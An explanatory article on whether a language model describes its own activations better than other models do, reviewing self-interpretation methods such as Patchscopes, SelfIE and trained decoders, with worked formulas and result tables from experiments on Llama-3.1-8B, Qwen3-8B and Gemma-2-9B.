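# Whether a language model decodes its own activations better than other models can

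## What does it mean for a model to decode its own activations?

A large language model turns text into numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are called activations, and nobody can tell what a given one stands for by looking at it. Since early 2024, researchers have developed methods that give some of these activations to a language model, which describes them in ordinary words. The describing model may be a copy of the model that produced the activations or a different model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that copies usually do better. The reason is much less clear. A model might have some special access to its own workings, or the copy might do better simply because it uses the same internal coordinates as the original and has learned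 the same facts.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector at a token position. It computes updates and adds them:

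$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention update brings in information from other token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) update works on each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. Many of the experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, in which each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

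Single entries in such a vector seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a recognisable kind of input. The strength of the response is the dot product of the activation with the direction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that responds to the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which a good description would be "city names". Suppose a toy model has only three numbers per activation, and its city direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the activation on "Tokyo" is (3, 4, 1), the dot product is 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, a strong response. If the activation on "chair" is (4, −3, 2), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, no response.

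In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. There also seem to be far more features than there are numbers in a vector, so the features have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that tries to pull them apart. It expands an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the few directions whose entries are not. In the standard version, training minimises

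$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The SAEs that Li, Guo and colleagues use expand each 4,096-number activation of Llama-3.1-8B into about 131,000 features. An SAE produces directions without names. To name them, an automated pipeline collects the passages on which a feature responds most strongly and has a language model write down what they share.

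### Handing a vector to a decoder

A more direct way to get a description is to put the vector into a prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues use prompts such as "What does [v] mean at layer 12?", where [v] is a placeholder. The decoder (the language model that describes the vector) looks up an embedding for every token except the placeholder, where the researchers insert the vector. All the layers then run normally. Attention carries information from the placeholder to later positions, as it would from an ordinary word, and the decoder continues the text one token at a time, ideally with "city names".

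A decoder can take a residual-stream vector in place of an embedding because an embedding is itself the first entry in the residual stream. In early experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues also tried vectors from other components of the target model (the model under study), but the decoders struggled to learn from them. The vector must also be the right length. Llama-3.1-70B uses vectors of 8,192 numbers, so it can't take one of 4,096 without a translation layer, here a matrix that converts one kind of vector into the other. The researchers also trained a translation layer for Qwen3-8B, although its vectors are the same length as Llama-3.1-8B's.

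The earliest versions of the method did not train the decoder. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, moved an activation from one prompt into another that invites a description, such as "Tell me facts about X". In one example, they ran the model Vicuna 13B on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activation at the last token, and patched it into a prompt that listed other names with short descriptions. With the activation from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself, with her dates and a mention of her humanitarian work. A weakness of the method, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, is that the layers after the patch can add information of their own. The output doesn't show whether Diana's dates were in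 the vector or were added by the decoder.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, independently developed nearly the same method, with prompts like "[X] Please repeat the previous message". They noticed that the model tends to add details that the vector doesn't encode. For example, given a vector that encodes only Mount Everest, it can write a sentence about Mount Everest being a popular tourist attraction. So they scored each word by how much more probable the inserted vector made it, compared with the same prompt and preceding words without the vector, which gives words that would have followed anyway a score near zero.

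Both methods give a model a kind of input that was absent from its training, a raw mid-layer activation in place of a word. The results can be fragile. When Li, Guo and colleagues ran SelfIE as a baseline, they had to try the vector at five strengths, from its original size to fifty times that, and keep the best answer.

The obvious remedy is to train the decoder for this task. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which takes much less memory. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tuned a decoder on activations paired with questions and correct answers. The activations came from conversations in which the assistant was instructed to play a character, such as a pirate, and the questions were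 about things like the assistant's tone. In its experiments, the decoder began as a copy of the target.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept this design and widened the training to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the activation. They also changed the insertion. Replacing the vector at the gap made activations grow excessively during training, so they add the new vector *v* to the vector *h* already there, after rescaling it to the same length:

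$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Li, Guo and colleagues take their training answers from interpretability tools. To describe features, a decoder receives a direction and a layer number, and training raises the probability it gives to the reference description. They train other decoders to predict what the target model will do when someone replaces one of its activations with one from another run (activation patching) or deletes part of its input (input ablation).

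### The privileged access hypothesis

Researchers can make a seemingly fair comparison by training several decoders for one target model on the same examples. One decoder starts from the target's own weights (self-decoding), and the others start from different models (cross-decoding). Li, Guo and colleagues' privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

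This hypothesis is about scores and doesn't specify what causes them. Barez and colleagues give a more substantive version, in which a model that interprets itself can reach internal variables that outside analysis of its behaviour does not reliably recover. In the comparison, however, the researchers give every decoder the relevant internal variable, so any difference in scores must come from what each decoder can do with that vector. Privileged access in a strict sense would mean that a model can get information about itself that an equally informed outside model cannot. A model's higher score on its own activations is evidence of such access only if the other decoders had the same information in a form they could use.

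A self-decoder starts with the target's weights, but training changes the decoder while the target stays fixed, so a somewhat different model ends up describing the original. Li, Guo and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining existing pretrained models is more useful than insisting on strict self-consistency. The term "self" applies even more loosely to the work of Karvonen and colleagues. They train each decoder on activations from one base model, then apply it to fine-tuned variants whose activations it has never received, so the decoder and target are different models that are both derived from the same base model.

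A self-decoder receives information about its own computation only after that computation has happened. Researchers copy the vector out after the target has processed the text, then give it to the decoder in a separate run, as part of a prompt. This is true even in Patchscopes and SelfIE, where both runs use identical weights. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition, which philosophers and AI researchers dispute.

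### Three reasons a copy might do better

One possible reason a model may decode its own activations better is that it shares their coordinates. Barez and colleagues explain that rotating the axes of the whole space preserves the computation, provided the weights change to match. If we give the first two numbers of every vector in the toy model a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), the city direction becomes (−0.8, 0.6, 0), the activation on "Tokyo" becomes (−4, 3, 1), and their dot product is still 5. But the activation on "chair" becomes (3, 4, 2), which is almost the same as the original activation on "Tokyo". A decoder made from the rotated model would therefore mistake the first model's "Tokyo" for a chair.

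There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to orient their activation spaces the same way. A copy of the target starts with the right orientation. Any other decoder has to learn it, through a translation layer or changes to its own weights, and how well it can do so depends on how similar the two models' underlying representations are. Barez and colleagues regard the evidence for strong convergence between models as fragile. If the copy's advantage comes only from sharing the target's coordinates, that advantage is real and useful but involves no special insight into the target.

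Shared knowledge is another candidate. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a target that has processed a text about someone named Alice, and a decoder that must infer Alice's country of origin from the activation. The activation may contain the country, or it may contain little more than the input text, in which case the decoder fills in the country from its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its own weights. A copy of the target has the same knowledge, including the same errors, so its answer will tend to agree with the target's in both cases. Something similar can happen with input ablation. When a copy of Qwen3-8B has to predict which answer Qwen3-8B would give to a multiple-choice problem without a hint, it can often get it right by just solving the problem.

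Real self-knowledge would go beyond both. The model would need information about how its own activations work, or a mechanism for reporting on them, that an outside model could not match even with a perfect translation layer and the same facts.

The three candidates lead to different expectations about how other decoders should compare with the copy:

| Source of the copy's advantage | Close relative of the target | Unrelated model of similar size | Larger model |
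|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinates | Almost as good as the copy | Worse, but catches up as the translation layer improves | Worse despite its size, until it has a good translation layer |
| Shared knowledge | Almost as good, if it learned the same facts | As good on facts both models have, worse where they differ | Good where the target is right, misleading where the target is ignorant or mistaken |
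| Self-knowledge | Worse on whatever sets it apart from the target | Worse even with good translation and the same facts | Worse even with good translation, and extra size does not close the gap |

These expectations assume that only one source is at work, but more than one can contribute in the same experiment. The mix should also vary with the task. For example, naming the city feature takes very little factual knowledge, while answering a question about Alice's country takes a lot.

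A larger model is a useful comparison because one might expect it to be better at describing anything. If it decodes the activations worse than the copy does, general ability cannot explain the copy's advantage. That result would not show which of the three sources is responsible, since a larger model could do worse under any of them.

The close relative is a more informative comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Guo and colleagues use Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and went through very similar training. If the copy's success came only from sharing the target's coordinates or knowledge, this relative should do almost as well, so a clear win for the copy would be evidence of self-knowledge. A tie is harder to interpret, because the two models may be so alike that anything the relative has learned about itself is also true of the target. The relative could then decode the target well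 by describing itself. To separate these explanations, experimenters need a target that differs from its relative in a known way, perhaps because they trained the difference in, and a question whose answer depends on that difference.

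## Does a model describe its own features better than other models do?

Li, Guo and colleagues published the most direct test of the privileged access hypothesis in November 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They trained several language models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the descriptions. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B did well, but two closely related models did as well or nearly as well. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of about the same size, did somewhat worse on the kind of vector it was trained on and much worse on other kinds.

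### Training the decoders

The features come from Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. Their descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists features with automatically written labels. Some labels are vague, such as "descriptive language and traits about individuals", which GPT-4o-mini wrote for a layer-22 feature in a smaller Llama Scope set. Li, Guo and colleagues treat these labels as the correct answers, both in training and in one of their tests. Neuronpedia had no features for layer 3, so the experiment covers 31 of the target's 32 layers.

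To make the decoder more likely to produce the reference label *d* for a feature with direction *v* at layer ℓ, the researchers minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(d \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big]$$

where *p* is the decoder's probability for the label and $\Pi_\ell$ is the translation layer for layer ℓ of the target. Suppose the label is "city names", and the decoder gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8. The whole label has a probability of 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.21.

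The three small Llama decoders take the vector without a translation layer. One is a copy of the target, Llama-3.1-8B. Another is its close relative Llama-3-8B, which lacks the target's further training on longer texts and more languages. The third, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the target after extra training to follow instructions in a chat. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the Llama models. It uses a separate translation layer for each layer of the target. These translation layers start out random and are trained together with its other weights. The researchers fully fine-tuned all four decoders and also trained a second copy of the target with LoRA.

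They then tested the decoders on three kinds of vectors. The first was 1,550 SAE features, 50 per layer, held out of training. The second was full activations, taken from the target while it processed web pages. A full activation mixes many features, and no decoder had trained on one. The third was activation differences. The researchers ran the target on two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and subtracted one activation from the other. The difference should mostly reflect the change from Paris to Rome.

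### Scoring a description

Each held-out SAE feature has a reference label, and GPT-4.1-mini judges how well the decoder's description matches it. The judge rates each match from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert the rating to a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. According to the examples in the judge's instructions, the description "mentions of dogs and cats" should get a 2 if the label is "references to farm animals", and "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" should get a 4 if the label is "references to music". When either 4 or 5 could apply, the judge should give a 5.

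The other metric does without a reference label. It uses a simulator, a separate language model that receives a description and a passage and predicts how strongly the described feature would respond to each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted responses $\hat a_t$ and the actual ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

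Here is a made-up example for the city feature, with two competing descriptions:

| | From | Paris | to | Tokyo | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual response | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Predicted from "city names" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted from "travel" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each row has a mean of 2. Subtracting it gives (−2, 2, −2, 3, −1) for the actual responses and (−2, 3, −2, 3, −2) for "city names". Multiplying these token by token and summing the products gives 4 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 2 = 25. The squares sum to 22 and 30, so the correlation is 25/√660, or 0.97. For "travel", the deviations are (0, 1, 0, 1, −2), the products sum to 7 and the squares to 6, so the correlation is 7/√132, or 0.61. Doubling every prediction would leave both correlations unchanged, so a description has to predict where a feature responds but not the absolute strength of the response.

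Even the reference labels average only 43.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect, because a short phrase leaves out a lot and the simulator makes mistakes. A decoder that scores 45 on held-out features is therefore doing about as well as anyone could expect.

For full activations and differences, the researchers treat the whole vector as a feature direction and measure the target's response along it in the same way. There is no reference label to compare with, so the simulator is the only metric. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels and web text, so it isn't independent of the labels and probably favours descriptions in the style of those labels. This would help all the trained decoders against untrained ones, but there is no obvious reason for it to help one trained decoder against another.

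### The copy ties with its relatives

The scores below are out of 100. For comparison, the table includes two methods that don't train a decoder. Untrained SelfIE keeps the best of five answers from the original Llama-3.1-8B. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature with the largest dot product with the new vector and returns that feature's label, without using a decoder.

| Decoder or method | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator | Activation differences, simulator |
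|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy, LoRA) | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Untrained SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, any layer | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
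| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

With the same kind of fine-tuning, the copy and Llama-3-8B score about the same. Llama-3-8B is ahead by 0.8 points on the judge score and 0.4 on activation differences, and the copy is ahead by 0.5 and 0.4 on the other two measures. The standard errors, which estimate how much a score would vary with another sample of vectors, are between 0.6 and 0.9. The LoRA copy has the best score on activation differences, 34.0, but it was trained differently, and the fully fine-tuned copy doesn't lead on that measure.

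Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the highest judge score, although its lead is well within the noise. On the three simulator scores, it trails the copy by 2 to 3 points. This gap is the best evidence in the Llama results that a model describes its own features better than a close relative does, but it isn't strong evidence. The instruction-tuned model received its prompts in a chat format, which could account for a small difference, and Llama-3-8B, which is also a different model from the target, shows no such deficit.

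Li, Guo and colleagues write in the caption to their results that a target's features are best explained "by itself and its variants". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that training a model to explain itself generally works better than training a different model. For feature descriptions, the scores support the caption's narrower claim. They show an advantage for the Llama family at this size, but don't establish whether the copy has anything that Llama-3-8B lacks. The related models succeed without a translation layer, which suggests that they share most of the target's coordinates. That could be enough to explain the tie.

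### Where Qwen falls behind

On held-out features, Qwen3-8B scores 5.9 points lower than the copy on the judge and 4.5 points lower on the simulator. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but Qwen still reaches about 90% of the copy's score on both. Given enough examples, an unrelated model can evidently learn to describe most of another model's features.

On full activations, Qwen drops to 21.1 while the copy scores 49.7, and on activation differences it gets 12.3 against 32.0. Neither decoder had trained on vectors like these. Poor language skills can't explain why the copy's training carried over and Qwen's didn't, because the nearest-neighbour method, which only looks up old labels, scores nearly twice as high as Qwen on full activations. Full activations also contain plenty that a decoder can use. The original Llama-3.1-8B gets 43.3 on them without any training, although that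 figure benefits from taking the best of five answers. The copy could apparently do most of what it does with full activations before the researchers trained it.

Qwen's translation layers are a more likely culprit. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, ran a set of experiments that show how such a map can go wrong. They left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct frozen and trained only an adapter, a small function that changes the vector before it enters the prompt. The simplest useful version multiplies the vector by one number and adds a fixed vector, the bias:

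$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

This version has 4,097 adjustable numbers. The most flexible version replaces α with a full matrix and has 16.8 million, as many as Qwen's translation layer for a single layer of the target.

When they trained both versions on vectors for Wikipedia topics, the full matrix did better on new topics. Its descriptions identified the right topic out of about 50,000 in 93.7% of cases, compared with 79.4% for the simple adapter. They then tested both on SAE features, which neither had been trained on. To score a description, they had a model write short conversations that fit it and counted how many activated the feature. The simple adapter's descriptions succeeded 39.3% of the time and the full matrix's only 22.1%, which is worse than the 30.1% they got with no trained adapter. When they trained the full matrix directly on SAE features, it overfitted and did worse on new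 features than a smaller adapter that kept the original direction mostly intact.

Qwen shows a similar pattern. It scores respectably on the kind of vector it trained on but below untrained SelfIE on full activations. It can't use a simple adapter because its coordinates differ from Llama's in every direction. It therefore has to learn a translation, which it may learn badly, while the copy needs none. The comparison is only an analogy, because Pepper and colleagues gave a Llama model vectors from its own family and did not try to translate between unrelated models. But a poorly learned translation would explain Qwen's drop without any self-knowledge in the copy. The researchers' larger decoder, Llama-3.1-70B, also needs translation, and it did much better on full activations when its translation layers had a better starting point.

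Qwen might also be worse at this task, whatever the target. Swapping the roles, so that both models describe Qwen's features, would test this. Li, Guo and colleagues make such a swap in their experiments on interventions but not for features. It would have been hard to do for features because, as Pepper and colleagues note, there were no high-quality public SAEs for Qwen when they wrote. Without the swap, the gap between Llama and Qwen combines any benefit of belonging to the target's family with any difference in how well the two models describe features in general.

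### How good are the labels and the judge?

A judge that compares descriptions with faulty labels will sometimes mark a good description as wrong. To find out how often, Li, Guo and colleagues read 100 outputs of a trained decoder that had received a score of 0. They attributed about 44% of these failures to labels that were noisy or plainly wrong and another 11% to mistakes by the judge. In one case, a feature responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its label referred to "computational or algorithmic processes", but the decoder correctly described it as concerning comparisons and contrasts.

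The researchers conclude that only about 27% of the zeros were genuine failures of the decoder. This count is generous to the decoder because it excludes a further 18% that they also class as decoder errors. Those zeros involved features that respond to fewer than one token in 100,000, which are hard to describe because there are so few examples. With these included, the decoder was at fault for about 45% of the zeros. The analysis also looks only at zeros, so it does not count how often a decoder got full marks for reproducing a wrong label.

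The copy scored 45.1 on the simulator, against 43.3 for the labels it trained on, which is further evidence that some of the labels are bad. A decoder can improve on its training labels because, if similar directions mostly have sensible labels, a few bad ones have little effect on what it learns. But a lead of 1.8 points is small, and the simulator is not a neutral measure.

Pepper and colleagues ran an independent check with the same Llama Scope labels. They trained one of their adapters on these labels and found that 44.6% of the conversations written from its descriptions made the feature respond, compared with 36.6% for the labels. Part of that lead arose because the researchers kept the most promising of six descriptions from each adapter. When they also had five paraphrases of each label to choose from, the labels' score rose to 41.1%. In a detection test, where a model uses a description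 to pick out the passages that make the feature respond, the adapter and the labels both scored 0.722, where 1 is perfect.

So the descriptions were more specific than the labels, but no better for recognising a feature in existing text. The gain also varies between models. The adapters beat the labels on both tests with Llama-3.3-70B, but with Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's instruction-tuned model, the best adapter did no better than the paraphrased labels on the writing test. Some labels are almost certainly very poor. For 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features, no version of the label produced a conversation that made the feature respond, while one of the adapter's descriptions did so in all ten attempts.

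These experiments also help to explain the low judge score of untrained SelfIE. The bias *b* accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the adapters' loss, even though it is the same for every feature and so can't contain information about any particular one. With a zero vector inserted, the bias alone produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. So much of what a decoder learns in training may be what a label normally looks like. This fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where training raised the judge score by 36 points but the simulator score by only 9.

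Li, Guo and colleagues compared the judge with one human annotator, who saw 100 pairs of outputs, each with its reference label, and decided which output was better or whether they were equally good. The judge and the annotator agreed exactly on 64 pairs and chose opposite winners on 3. The reported agreement of 81.25% includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the annotator called a tie and the judge's scores differed by one step. With only one annotator, the comparison can't show how often people agree with each other on such pairs, which is the natural standard for the judge.

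The comparison between decoders is still useful, because they all learned from the same labels and were scored by the same judge, and random mistakes largely average out over 1,550 features. Random mistakes would also tend to shrink real differences, so the true gap between Qwen and the copy could be somewhat larger than 5.9 points. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a decoder that learned the patterns in the labels especially well, including their mistakes, would get a higher judge score than its understanding of the features justifies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could be an example, since it ranks first on the judge score but below the copy on every simulator score. The copy and its relatives are too close for the judge score alone to show which is better.

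### Learning from fewer examples

The copy's lead over Qwen is larger when training data is limited. Li, Guo and colleagues trained both models on subsets of the features. The smallest subset had 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, which gave about 32,000 examples. With this subset, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final score, depending on the metric and the kind of vector, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

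On the judge, the copy scored 71% and Qwen 35%, or roughly 54 and 25 points. Qwen was well below the 40.1 points that Llama-3.1-8B gets as an untrained decoder. The alternatives needed between 1,000 and 10,000 examples per layer, depending on the method, to overtake untrained SelfIE. The copy with 0.8% of the data also came close to the nearest-neighbour method with all of it, which is why the researchers claim that self-explanation is about a hundred times more data-efficient than looking up labels.

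Percentages of a final score make the copy look a little better than they should, because it doesn't start from zero. Untrained SelfIE already scores 40.1, which is 53% of the trained copy's 76.2. The difference from Qwen is still large, and it has practical value because good descriptions are expensive to produce and a copy needs far fewer of them.

Li, Guo and colleagues speculate that the copy needs so little training because it can reuse circuits that already connect its activations with words. The adapters of Pepper and colleagues are consistent with this. Training only 4,097 numbers, with every weight of the model frozen, produced descriptions that rival the labels, and the gains tapered off after 20,000 to 30,000 examples. The model must already have had most of what it needed to put such vectors into words.

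But shared coordinates would also produce this kind of head start. Before Qwen can describe anything, it has to learn a translation matrix with nearly 17 million entries for each layer, starting from random numbers and with only 1,024 examples per layer. Neither the copy nor Llama-3-8B needs such a matrix, so comparing those two would be more informative, but the researchers ran the data-efficiency test only with the copy, Qwen and the nearest-neighbour methods. If Llama-3-8B learned as quickly as the copy, the head start would be common to the whole model family. If it needed noticeably more examples, that would suggest something specific to the target, even though the two end up with the same scores.

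### A relative that beats the model itself

Li, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target. This time, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma described the base model's features better than the copy of the base model did, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. That 13.6-point gap is several times larger than any gap among the three small Llama models.

Taken literally, the privileged access hypothesis fails here, because another model explains the target more accurately than a copy of the target does. This result is less of a problem for the looser claim that models from the same family describe the target best. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually leaves much of its internal organisation in place. Pepper and colleagues note, citing earlier work by others, that SAEs trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B transfer well to the instruction-tuned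 version. The instruction-tuned Gemma probably interprets the base model's vectors about as well as the copy does, and it has been trained much more on answering questions. It is unclear why the same kind of tuning gave Llama no comparable benefit. In Gemma, any advantage the copy has from being the same model is smaller than the instruction-tuned model's advantage from extra training.

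## Does a model predict the effects of interventions on itself better?

The feature experiments left open whether Qwen3-8B is a weaker decoder than Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama never had to describe Qwen's features. Li, Guo and colleagues ran two further experiments in which each model serves as both target and decoder. The decoder predicts what the target will answer after the researchers replace one of its activations (activation patching) or delete part of its prompt (the hint task). In both experiments, a copy of the target made better predictions than the other model. But at least half of the copy's lead on activation patching seems not to depend on seeing an activation, and the hint task doesn't involve one. A copy can often predict the target's answer by working through the same question and reporting what it would answer itself.

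### Patching Rome into Paris

The patching experiment reuses pairs of prompts like "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. In this example, both prompts are followed by an instruction to respond with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". Limiting the possible answers makes it easy to tell whether a patch has changed the model's answer.

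On the Paris prompt, the target should answer France. The researchers run it on the Rome prompt as well and choose a token position *t*, such as the city name, and a block of layers *B*. Each block is a quarter of the target's layers. They average the Rome activations at that position over the block:

$$v = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B} h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{Rome}})$$

Then they run the Paris prompt again and overwrite the activation at that position with *v* in every layer of the block. If the patch transfers the city, the target now outputs "Italy". Patching a whole block changes the answer more often than patching a single layer would, and averaging means the decoder needs only one vector.

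The decoder reads the full Paris prompt, the name of the patched token, the layers and the vector *v*. The researchers ask it how the patch would change the output. It never reads the Rome prompt, so the vector is its only direct evidence about Rome. If the patch worked, the correct reply is that the most likely output would change to Italy; otherwise, it is that the output would still be France.

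An exact match requires the decoder to predict correctly both whether the answer changes and what it is after the patch. The researchers also score these two predictions separately. For the first, they use an F1 score, which combines the fraction of predicted changes that were real with the fraction of real changes that the decoder predicted. They average the F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged" so that a decoder can't do well by always making the same prediction.

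| Target | Decoder | Exact match | Changed or not (F1) | Answer named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B (copy) | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Copy, without the activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy, without the activation | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
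| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

The copy leads by 9.9 points when Qwen is the target and by 6.9 when Llama is. The standard errors on exact match are 0.4 for Qwen and 0.7 for Llama, so chance can't explain either lead.

### A hint at the end of an exam question

The input ablation experiment uses MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Suppose a question asks who the first US president was, with Washington as option A and Adams as option B. The researchers add a hint that points to a random option, say B, and run the target with and without the hint. The target must answer with only a letter, so it can't write out any reasoning.

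The decoder reads the question, the options and the hint, followed by "If the hint were removed how would the assistant answer change?" The correct reply is that the output would change to A if the target answered B with the hint and A without it, or that it would stay A if the target answered A both times.

In this task, both decoders receive exactly the same text and no activations, so the copy can't gain anything from reading the target's coordinates more easily.

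| Target | Decoder | Exact match | Changed or not (F1) | Answer named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B (copy) | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

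The untrained models do very badly on both tasks. Formatting isn't the reason, because the researchers wrote the prompts so that nearly every reply would have the right form. Untrained Llama's F1 of 33.4 on hints is almost exactly what a decoder would get by always giving the same verdict on a balanced set. In an earlier version of the experiment, untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases. The two models might in principle be able to work out how they react to a hint, but they don't report it without training.

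The hints also differ between the targets. Qwen's hint is "The answer is B", while Llama's gives B as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". The researchers adjusted the wording so that each target would have enough examples of both changed and unchanged answers. The different hints make it risky to compare scores across targets. Qwen scores 83.4 on itself and 56.7 on Llama, but some of that difference may be because Llama's reaction to an irrelevant hint is harder to predict. Comparing two decoders on the same target avoids this problem, since both read the same hints.

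### Why the researchers test both directions

Some or all of Qwen's 25.3-point lead on hints might come from Qwen being better at this kind of prediction, whichever model is the target. If Qwen had been the only target, the whole lead would have looked like a benefit of self-explanation. Testing both models as targets makes it possible to estimate how much of the lead comes from Qwen's general skill at prediction.

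Suppose that a score is the sum of the decoder's general skill, the ease of predicting the target, and a bonus δ that applies only when decoder and target start as the same model:

$$\text{score}(D,T) = \text{skill}_D + \text{ease}_T + \delta\,[D = T]$$

The copy's lead on Qwen is then δ plus Qwen's extra skill, and its lead on Llama is δ minus that extra skill. Averaging the two leads cancels the extra skill and leaves δ, the bonus. On hints, the leads are 25.3 and 7.1, so the bonus is 16.2 points and Qwen's extra skill is 9.1. On patching, the leads are 9.9 and 6.9, so the bonus is 8.4 points and Qwen's extra skill is only 1.5. Real scores may not be additive, and four numbers are too few to test whether they are, but a difference in skill alone could not have put the copy ahead on both models.

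The earlier version of the hint experiment shows what happens when the skill gap is larger. There, Llama scored 18.2 on itself, below its untrained score of 21.0, while Qwen scored 33.1 on Llama. The privileged access hypothesis failed when judged by which model predicts Llama best. Li, Guo and colleagues argued that a different form of privileged access remained, because each decoder predicted itself better than it predicted the other model (62.7 against 33.1 for Qwen, and 18.2 against 14.6 for Llama). That is the risky comparison across targets. Still, the same arithmetic gives a bonus of 16.6 points, close to the later figure, and a skill gap of 31.5 points, large enough to hide the bonus. In the revised results Llama does much better, and each model's copy predicts it better than the other model does.

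### What is left when the activation is withheld

To test whether the copy did better at patching because it read the vector better, the researchers trained each copy again without the vector. The decoder still had the Paris prompt, the patched token and the layers. Qwen's exact match on itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Each copy still beat the other model, which did have the vector and scored 54.1 on Qwen and 41.7 on Llama.

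When the copy has no activation to read, 5.8 points of Qwen's 9.9-point lead (59%) and 3.5 points of Llama's 6.9-point lead (51%) remain. These figures probably understate how much of the lead doesn't depend on the activation, because they compare a copy without the activation to another model that has it.

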